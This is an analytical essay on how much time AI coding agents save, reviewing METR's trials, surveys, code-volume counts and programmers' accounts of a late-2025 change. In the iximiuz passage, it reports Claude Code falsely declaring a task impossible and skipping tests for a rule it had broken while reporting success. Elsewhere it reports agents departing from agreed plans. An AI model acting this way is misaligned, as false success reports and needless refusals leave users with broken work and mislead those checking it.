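An agent can finish a long job without saving its user any time. The user still has to describe the job, check the result and repair it, and might have done the work quickly without the agent. To measure the time saved, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without AI. METR began two such trials in 2025. In the first, AI slowed experienced programmers down. The second covered late 2025, when some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which distorted the results.

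### The early 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to take part.

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
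2. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so nobody could tailor a task to the tools.
3. On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, submitted it for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' estimates, and METR corrected for this.

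The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took about 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what was measured is a good reason to distrust later claims based on programmers' impressions.

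### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their projects thoroughly, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years.

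Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, when AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. Together, that is about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task.

This fits the delegation rule, because a developer with five years on a project can do many tasks quickly but has to spend longer explaining its unwritten conventions.

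Inexperience with the tools is another possible cause, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. METR also found that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so they may have been doing more than the task required, though the evidence for this was mixed. METR cautioned against relying on any one explanation, because 246 tasks are too few to test so many.

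The result applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues said it was compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also found early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, often wrote the core of a change correctly but omitted documentation, tests or required formatting. In METR's later study, maintainers wanted more work on about half of the changes that passed tests. An agent with those weaknesses could save a lot of time on a weekend project but none on a mature project with strict reviewers.

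### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 24 February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from more varied projects, some smaller and newer. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories.

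| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers are the better comparison over time, although only 10 of the original 16 returned. Both later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR reported one estimate per group for the whole trial, so the figures can't show whether AI began to help more in November or December.

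METR called these results an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

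An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each, but the other five take five hours each because she has to correct its mistakes. She can tell in advance which tasks AI will speed up.

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
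| All ten | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Eight, holding back two of the best | 32 | 28 | −12.5% |
| Six, holding back four of the best | 24 | 26 | +8% |

AI saves her a quarter of her time in every row, but in the last row the trial would show a slowdown. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because she removes the tasks before METR assigns them.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR required them to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

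METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept work they disliked. Based on its interviews, METR judged that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But because pay also fell, the rise in refusals isn't a reliable measure of how much agents had improved.

Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes describing the task, leaves the agent running for 50 minutes and spends 15 minutes reviewing the result. AI appears to add 25% to the task's time if she reports all 75 minutes, but to cut it by 58% if she reports only the 25 minutes she worked on it herself.

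METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true saving and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considered its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

The lower-bound argument assumes that developers held back tasks on which AI really would have saved more time. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that developers' expectations in the second trial were at least partly right. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

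Even so, the developers seem to have expected too much, because an hour is 12% of a task only if the task takes more than eight hours.

TFD also estimated the saving for each developer, and the highest was 25%. To correct roughly for the missing data, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were absent and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the sample, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, including the one-hour cut-off, and gave no intervals.

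The true saving could also be larger than that figure, because the data contain little about people who refused to take part or about tasks that agents cut from 20 hours to 2. It could be much larger if such tasks were common, but the data can't show how common they were.

### Three measures of a gain

Because of METR's difficulties, researchers turned to transcripts, surveys and counts of merged code. These methods often give much larger figures, partly because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five.

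In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) separated three kinds of gain. The gain on old tasks is how much faster a person could now do the work she did before AI. The gain on new tasks is how much longer her present work would have taken without AI. The gain in value is how much more her work is worth. If she divides her time sensibly, the three rank as follows:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

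METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and she still splits her day equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. Her old work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. Her new work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speedup of 50%.

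The measures differ more as AI gets faster. In a second example, AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one. The gain is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and the gain in value is 124% under the formula METR used.

People also start doing things that weren't worth the effort before, such as building an attractive dashboard for data only one person will look at. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". AI may save 20 hours on one, but if the result is worth only half an hour of the person's time, crediting AI with 20 hours is misleading.

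### Transcripts from METR's staff

METR's Amy Deng tried to measure time savings without making anyone work without AI. Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026. One model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng compared this estimate with the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

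By hand, the staff's work would have taken an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. This ratio is the speedup on new tasks, and Deng considered it a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. One person reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those three and a half accounted for about 47% of the estimated time by hand.

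The model's estimates typically differed from 34 human estimates by no more than a factor of two or three, and most were too high. The count of human time may also be too low, because it leaves out any ten-minute period when someone read code without typing.

The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours in meetings and four hours working with Claude Code, which makes her four times as fast at that work. Her eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, a 2.5-fold speedup. But if she had also split her day equally before AI, that earlier day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, only a 1.6-fold speedup.

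The person with the largest saving had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.5. People in METR's trials did tasks one at a time, so the results may not reflect an advantage of agents that can work unattended. Deng also thought some of the extra parallel work might be worth less.

### What technical workers reported

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The lower figures for value would make sense if people were using AI partly for less important tasks.

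On one question, the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The trial had different participants, so both results could be right, but the survey isn't enough to determine how much anyone had gained.

METR also cautioned that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

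### Eight times as much code

Counts of merged code don't rely on programmers' memory, and they show when output began to rise. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer by hand, then added up the median estimates for each contributor's day. A daily total above 24 hours is more work than anyone could have done alone.

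Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR supplied figures for the previous two quarters. The table shows figures from both sources.

| Quarter | Codex days with at least 12 hours' estimated work | Codex days with at least 24 hours' | Anthropic's merged code per person |
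|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% | Not given |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% | Not given |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 2.5 times the earlier level |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 5.8 times |
| April–June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 8 times |

Both series had their largest percentage increase between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. This is better evidence for a change that winter than METR's trial could provide. But quarterly figures can't show whether the change came in December or February, and Kwa thought Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before the public did. Anthropic's increase may therefore have come before customers could have matched it.

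Neither count measures time saved on a fixed set of tasks. On the median pull request in Epoch's data, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Engineers without AI would also have built less or built it differently, so Epoch treated its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Anthropic said its eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

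Kwa tried to work out how much a researcher's total output would have to rise to explain eight times as much code. His simplest model is

gain in output = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He assumed that β was 50% and that AI didn't help with any other work, which gives √8, or about 2.8 times. Applied to the earlier quarters, the same formula gives 1.6 times for the end of 2025 and 2.4 times for the start of 2026.

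Kwa found that this result barely depends on whether coding can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers who became faster at coding would spend less time on it, so they must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. They would also have much more time for everything else. If coding can replace most other work, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller increase in speed would explain the same amount of code. The gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 times across a wide range of assumptions between these cases.

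It depends much more on β and on what the extra lines are worth. If researchers had spent only a quarter of their time coding, the first formula would give 1.7 times. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks that allowed AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa corrected for this, and for AI helping more with unimportant code, which lowered his estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Overall, he judged that coding agents had probably raised each researcher's output by about 2.5 times, but some of his METR colleagues disagreed.

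Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In April it said that AI had come "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa pointed out that this can be consistent with his own claim, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. Under one formula he cited, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

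### Faster coding and slower review

Results from other companies are smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers at Microsoft who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. It used the record of engineers who had adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

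A 24% rise in output is close to what METR measured for its returning developers, since doing each task in 18% less time allows about 22% more tasks. But the two studies aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the additional gain from terminal agents. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the tools, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of them. Output was measured in merged pull requests, and a programmer can merge more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

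*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its engineers to double their output. Merged pull requests per person approached that level only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Developers merged about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% as they used it more. The gain was mostly in newer projects, with little in old ones, which fits the slowdown METR found in mature code. AI users did not clearly gain more after any of three major model releases. This is evidence against a sudden improvement in the agents, although a large improvement would also produce gradual gains if developers needed months to learn how to use them.

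Reviewers at the company could not keep up with the extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem across 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of that gain reached the firms' software output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An agent can therefore save its user time but take up a colleague's, and a trial that times only the user will miss the colleague's extra work.

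### Does a better model get more done?

In June 2026, a US export directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had been using it. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of the developers' pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3.

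The merge rate had little room to rise, because more than nine in ten of these developers' pull requests were already being merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, their own authors had merged 95%. A better model might have saved developers hours or prevented bugs without changing the merge rate. Hua also compared developers who switched models during 2026 with those who did not. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a modest gain remains possible.

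### Later randomised experiments

Two randomised experiments in 2026 avoided METR's problem of developers refusing to work without AI, but neither studied professional programmers. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game using either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about their own code.

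Next, all the students had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete code. They did worse than other students with the same level of initial success. The agent used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and a newer one might write code that is easier to follow. Still, a programmer who does not understand her code will find it harder to notice the agent's mistakes.

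In March 2026, Anthropic began a larger experiment with social scientists who analyse data but had not adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them Claude Code for two months and compared them with a control group (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, Anthropic, 2026). Those with access were more likely to use AI to clean data, analyse it and check their results. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for the extra projects to become papers.

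## What programmers reported and did around December 2025

Programmers' own accounts and Anthropic's records of Claude Code use cover November and December 2025 more closely than METR's trials, which could not show whether agents began to help more in either month. Most of the accounts describe a sudden change, while the records mostly show gradual ones.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade of improvement. As Willison noted that week, Karpathy meant something broader than coding tools, closer to an employee or intern that could remember what people told it and operate a computer. But he had also tried Claude Code and Codex on nanochat, his 8,000-line program for training a small chatbot, and found them "net unhelpful". They wrote routine code well but kept misunderstanding nanochat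 because its code was unconventional.

Andrej Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left 20% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In December he left about 80% to agents and did 20% by hand. He thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month.

He still found that agents made false assumptions and built on them without checking, seldom asked for clarification, and didn't object when they should have. They left dead code behind and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut them as soon as he complained. He delegated 80% of the coding but still supervised the agents, and he advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He said the main benefit was being able to take on more projects, rather than finishing the same ones faster.

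His two verdicts may also be based on different kinds of work. He described nanochat as dense, unusual code, whereas the video dashboard he later gave as an example is a fairly common kind of program. Even in October, agents might have done better on a dashboard than on nanochat.

### Willison's "November inflection"

Willison did more than anyone else to date the change to November, but he didn't notice it at first. Anthropic had given him early access to Opus 4.5, and he spent a weekend using it on one of his software libraries. The model did most of the work on 20 commits that changed 39 files. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) wrote that his access ran out on the Sunday evening with work still to do, so he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He thought his tasks were too easy to tell the two models apart.

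Three weeks later Willison had Codex, running GPT-5.2, translate a program for reading web pages from Python to JavaScript. It took four and a half hours and went better than he expected. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like "an inflection point", where models improve incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Even this well-known claim of a sudden change therefore assumed that the models themselves had improved gradually.

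His account was firmer by the anniversary of Opus 4.5's release. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalled that Opus 4.5 was the first model whose results in Claude Code were generally right by default. Before that, he corrected the agent so often that it wasn't clearly saving him time, and he didn't use it every day.

The two accounts are compatible, because a weekend on a familiar project may be too short to reveal a lower rate of corrections. But people's memories of the dates are imprecise. Willison's January post and *November Inflection*, by the software author Martin Fowler (2026), both put GPT-5.2 in November, although it came out in December. By September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) was pairing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2.

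### Other programmers, for and against

Willison collected similar accounts on his blog. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the *New York Times* that Claude Code had always been helpful but "suddenly got much better" in November. It could now work for an hour and produce whole websites that were flawed but credible. Max Woolf, who called himself a sceptic, wrote in February that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had tried AI tools periodically for two years and thought them "garbage" each time. He tried again that winter and in a few days built a lighting application for an audience of three people.

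Others gave later or vaguer dates. levon003 (2026), in *My personal tipping point*, gave the week of 12 to 16 January as the first in which agents wrote most of the author's code. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, stopped writing code by hand sometime in late 2025 and realised it only afterwards.

Willison filed the accounts he collected under the label "november-2025-inflection", so the collection favours people who agree there was an inflection. Someone who tried Opus 4.5 and noticed nothing special also has less reason to write about it.

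The most striking figures came from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic and has a direct commercial interest in it. He said in late December that he had landed 259 pull requests in 30 days and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line (Willison, 2025). *Are we in a coding overhang*, a LessWrong post from the same day, noted his incentive to promote the product and said that many of the pull requests might be small fixes. His figures also don't show how much direction he gave or how much work he threw away. Willison has a smaller commercial interest, since his site accepts sponsors, including a seller of AI code review in September 2026.

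iximiuz, a programmer with more than 15 years' experience, gave one of the most detailed accounts on the other side. In about a month, mostly January 2026, agents wrote most of the 50,000 or more lines that iximiuz added to a working product. But they needed constant direction.

One job, adding support for a second cloud storage service, looked ideal for an unattended agent because it was well defined and had thorough tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex both failed after hours of work, and Claude Code wrongly declared the requirements impossible. The agent succeeded only after iximiuz dropped one requirement, got a simpler version working, and then asked for the missing part. On another job, Claude Code introduced a security hole, skipped the tests for a rule it hadn't followed, and reported success. Even so, iximiuz estimated that the storage feature took about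 a day instead of a week, and the second job two days instead of at least a week.

iximiuz wrote that "things haven't changed dramatically since 2023", but the remark was aimed at claims that people without experience could now build anything. The same account describes productivity that would have been unthinkable in mid-2025. It differs from Karpathy's less than it first appears, since both programmers gave agents most of the typing and neither trusted them unsupervised with important code. iximiuz had also switched to Claude Code by about October, after it gradually overtook Cursor, so some of the improvement came before Opus 4.5.

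Comments on the LessWrong post were just as divided. One programmer spent a few hours writing designs with Claude, then had it work through long task lists alone and finish what would have been weeks of coding. Another asked Opus 4.5 to restore a user's session after a lost connection. The model couldn't design a working solution, and when the programmer supplied one, it left out the essential step. The tests exposed the omission, but the model then tried a fix that wasn't in the plan.

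### What Claude Code users did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used the product over the same months. Some of its figures compare usage at different dates, and others compare newer users with more experienced ones.

| Record | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length that 1 turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 |
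| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | The same months, ranging from 40 to 55 seconds |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |
| Success on staff's hardest tasks | Not given | Twice as high | August and December 2025 |

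The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when new models came out. If the growth was steady, more than half of it came before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested two causes: its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with narrower tasks at work.

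The first cause alone could have produced the drop. Suppose two in every 1,000 turns by existing users last more than 45 minutes, while newcomers have no turns that long. Once newcomers account for half of all turns, only one turn in 1,000 will last more than 45 minutes. The reported figure would fall to 45 minutes from a higher value, even though existing users had changed nothing. New users can also keep the median low while experienced users delegate more.

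Users gradually made more use of full auto-approval, or YOLO mode, as they gained experience. This is separate from the share of individual approval prompts they accepted, which was already above 90%. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool would have stopped long before that. A user's 750th session was also probably with a newer model than the first, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from that of newer models.

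Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which is consistent with a change in how they supervised it. Users who turn off approval prompts can't refuse a bad action in advance, so they have to stop the agent while it works. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Harder tasks may also need more correction, so the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced users were more attentive.

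The figures from Anthropic's staff are the most direct evidence that results improved, since they measure success as well as behaviour. But Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded, and the staff were unusually skilled users of their own product. The figures also cover only two dates, so they can't show whether the success rate doubled steadily or rose all at once in November.

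### Turn length and deployment overhang

Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on speed as well as on how much the user delegates. A job that takes an agent 40 minutes will take 20 if the model works twice as fast, and may take 20 if two subagents share it evenly, but the user has delegated just as much in each case. A slow test suite lengthens the turn while the agent waits. Claude can also shorten a turn by stopping to ask a question, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

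Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that some long Claude Code turns contained little work, based on records from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. One agent spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another just checked on something every ten minutes. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. Very long turns produced about 20 times as many commits as ordinary ones, but lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn.

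In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption in spring 2026, then settled near 90, within the range of its predecessor. Users may have tried their most ambitious jobs on the new model first, so a jump in turn length at a release can reflect curiosity. If a better model also works faster, a smooth trend can hide a real gain.

Anthropic concluded from its own records that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It reasoned that if ability alone determined the length of the longest turns, they would have jumped at each release, but they had not. It also contrasted METR's horizon of almost five hours for Opus 4.5 with the longest turns, which lasted 42 minutes, though it was cautious about comparing the two.

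The agent's speed explains part of the contrast. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 289 minutes in about 41 minutes. The longest turns may therefore have included tasks near the model's 50% horizon, in which case programmers left much less of its ability unused than the two figures suggest. Most turns were far shorter, but many jobs are small and don't need long turns. Some of the remaining caution was also reasonable, since Opus 4.5 failed about one in five of METR's half-hour tasks.

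The LessWrong post suggested that even people at the leading companies were still learning to use what agents could already do, and that better technique could bring perhaps tenfold improvements. One commenter got better work from Claude Code by asking it to review the code it had just written. Karpathy had compared agents to a "powerful alien tool" that came with no manual, in a post that Code with Andrea's *January 2026* (2026) quotes. If users were still learning, agents' results could have kept improving for months without a new model.

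### Seven months of sessions

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to determine from the transcripts who had made each decision. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

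How much users delegated depended partly on their knowledge of the subject. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often. Anthropic counted success as verified only when there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work, so even people in software jobs reached it in only about 30% of sessions. Unverified sessions were not necessarily failures, and about nine in ten sessions that produced code were at least partly successful.

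The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Part of this drop could come from a change in what people used the tool for, because operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20%. But fixing also became less common relative to other software work, falling from about 77 sessions for every 100 spent building, testing or planning in October to 48 in April. Agents making fewer mistakes would produce this decline, but more skilled users could too.

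Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found the average rose by 27%. The estimate is rough, but it suggests people were giving agents larger jobs. The company's summary of these trends doesn't break them down by month.

### Adoption on GitHub

Coding agents leave traces in public projects, such as settings files and commit messages that name the agent as co-author. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces by mid-October 2025 and that adoption was "growing steeply". In *Agentic Much?* (2026), the same team examined 128,018 projects and put the share at 22% to 29%. According to Anthropic's June study, the share had more than doubled since late 2025.

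These figures count any project with a trace of an agent, even if the agent wrote only a handful of commits. In early February, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) put Claude Code's share of all public commits at 4% in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, and forecast that it would exceed 20% by the end of the year.

Important older projects changed later. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) studied open-source packages that much other software relies on. Commits naming Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 325 in January and 753 in February. The share of all commits that declared help from an AI assistant grew from 0.08% in August 2025 to 4.92% in July 2026. Some of this increase may come from programmers becoming more willing to disclose AI use, and the figures exclude undisclosed use.

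Adoption of agents was much higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample by June, with many projects built almost entirely by them. This supports addyo's suggestion, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, that Karpathy's new way of working may suit new or personal projects better than established ones.

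### Four explanations

The change may have come from a sudden improvement in the models, from steady progress that eventually made them useful enough, from better tools and growing trust, or from publicity and free time over the holidays. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Longest turns | Dates people give | Use after the holidays |
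|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in ability | Rise sharply in late November | Soon after the releases | Rises quickly and stays high |
| Threshold | Grow smoothly | Spread out, depending on the work | Keeps rising as agents manage harder jobs |
| Tools and trust | Grow smoothly | Spread out, depending on experience | Keeps rising as users learn |
| Publicity and holidays | Peak around the new year | Close together in December and January | Falls back |

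Of the possible explanations, a jump in ability best matches what programmers reported but is the least consistent with the records. The longest turns had been growing since September and did not lengthen sharply in November. Willison noticed no loss of speed when he went back to the older model. METR's results showed no clear jump either, and a LessWrong commenter's statistical test of them found the last break in the trend at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024. Returning sceptics such as Ashworth offer some support, but steady growth would also have looked sudden after months away. The best evidence for a jump is Opus 4.5's advance on Carlini's compiler task, though Opus 4.6 soon made another.

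The threshold explanation accounts for the smooth records, and for why programmers disagree when they do different work. An agent could be good enough for Ford's side projects in November and still not be good enough for iximiuz's production code in January. The explanation also predicts further thresholds as agents improve. Willison counted two more within a year, one when Claude Fable 5 came out in June and another for 3D modelling and games that autumn.

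A threshold doesn't easily explain why so many people named the same few weeks. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by only 37% in two months. Two programmers whose jobs differed tenfold in length would reach their thresholds about 14 months apart. Either the programmers' needs were unusually similar, or something else made them all look at the agents at the same time.

Growing trust explains the rise in auto-approval with experience and the slow growth in turn length. It may also be one reason some developers in METR's trial refused to work without AI. But trust alone can't explain why Anthropic's staff succeeded twice as often on their hardest tasks, or why people who began with little trust changed their minds within days. Better tools could also have raised success rates, although METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over simpler harnesses.

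The holidays best explain why the dates are so close together. Fowler thought the Christmas break reinforced the change because busy people finally had time to try the new models, and Willison remembered tinkering with them in December before using them for real work in January. The longest turns peaked around the holidays and then became shorter, as this explanation predicts.

The holiday explanation's other predictions fail. The longest turns began to grow almost three months before Christmas, and Anthropic's staff were improving their results from August. Use didn't fall after the holidays. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, contributed little code for most of 2025, but his activity rose in December and stayed high in January and February. In the critical packages that Nesbitt studied, the largest increases came in February and March, when most programmers had been back at work for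 weeks.
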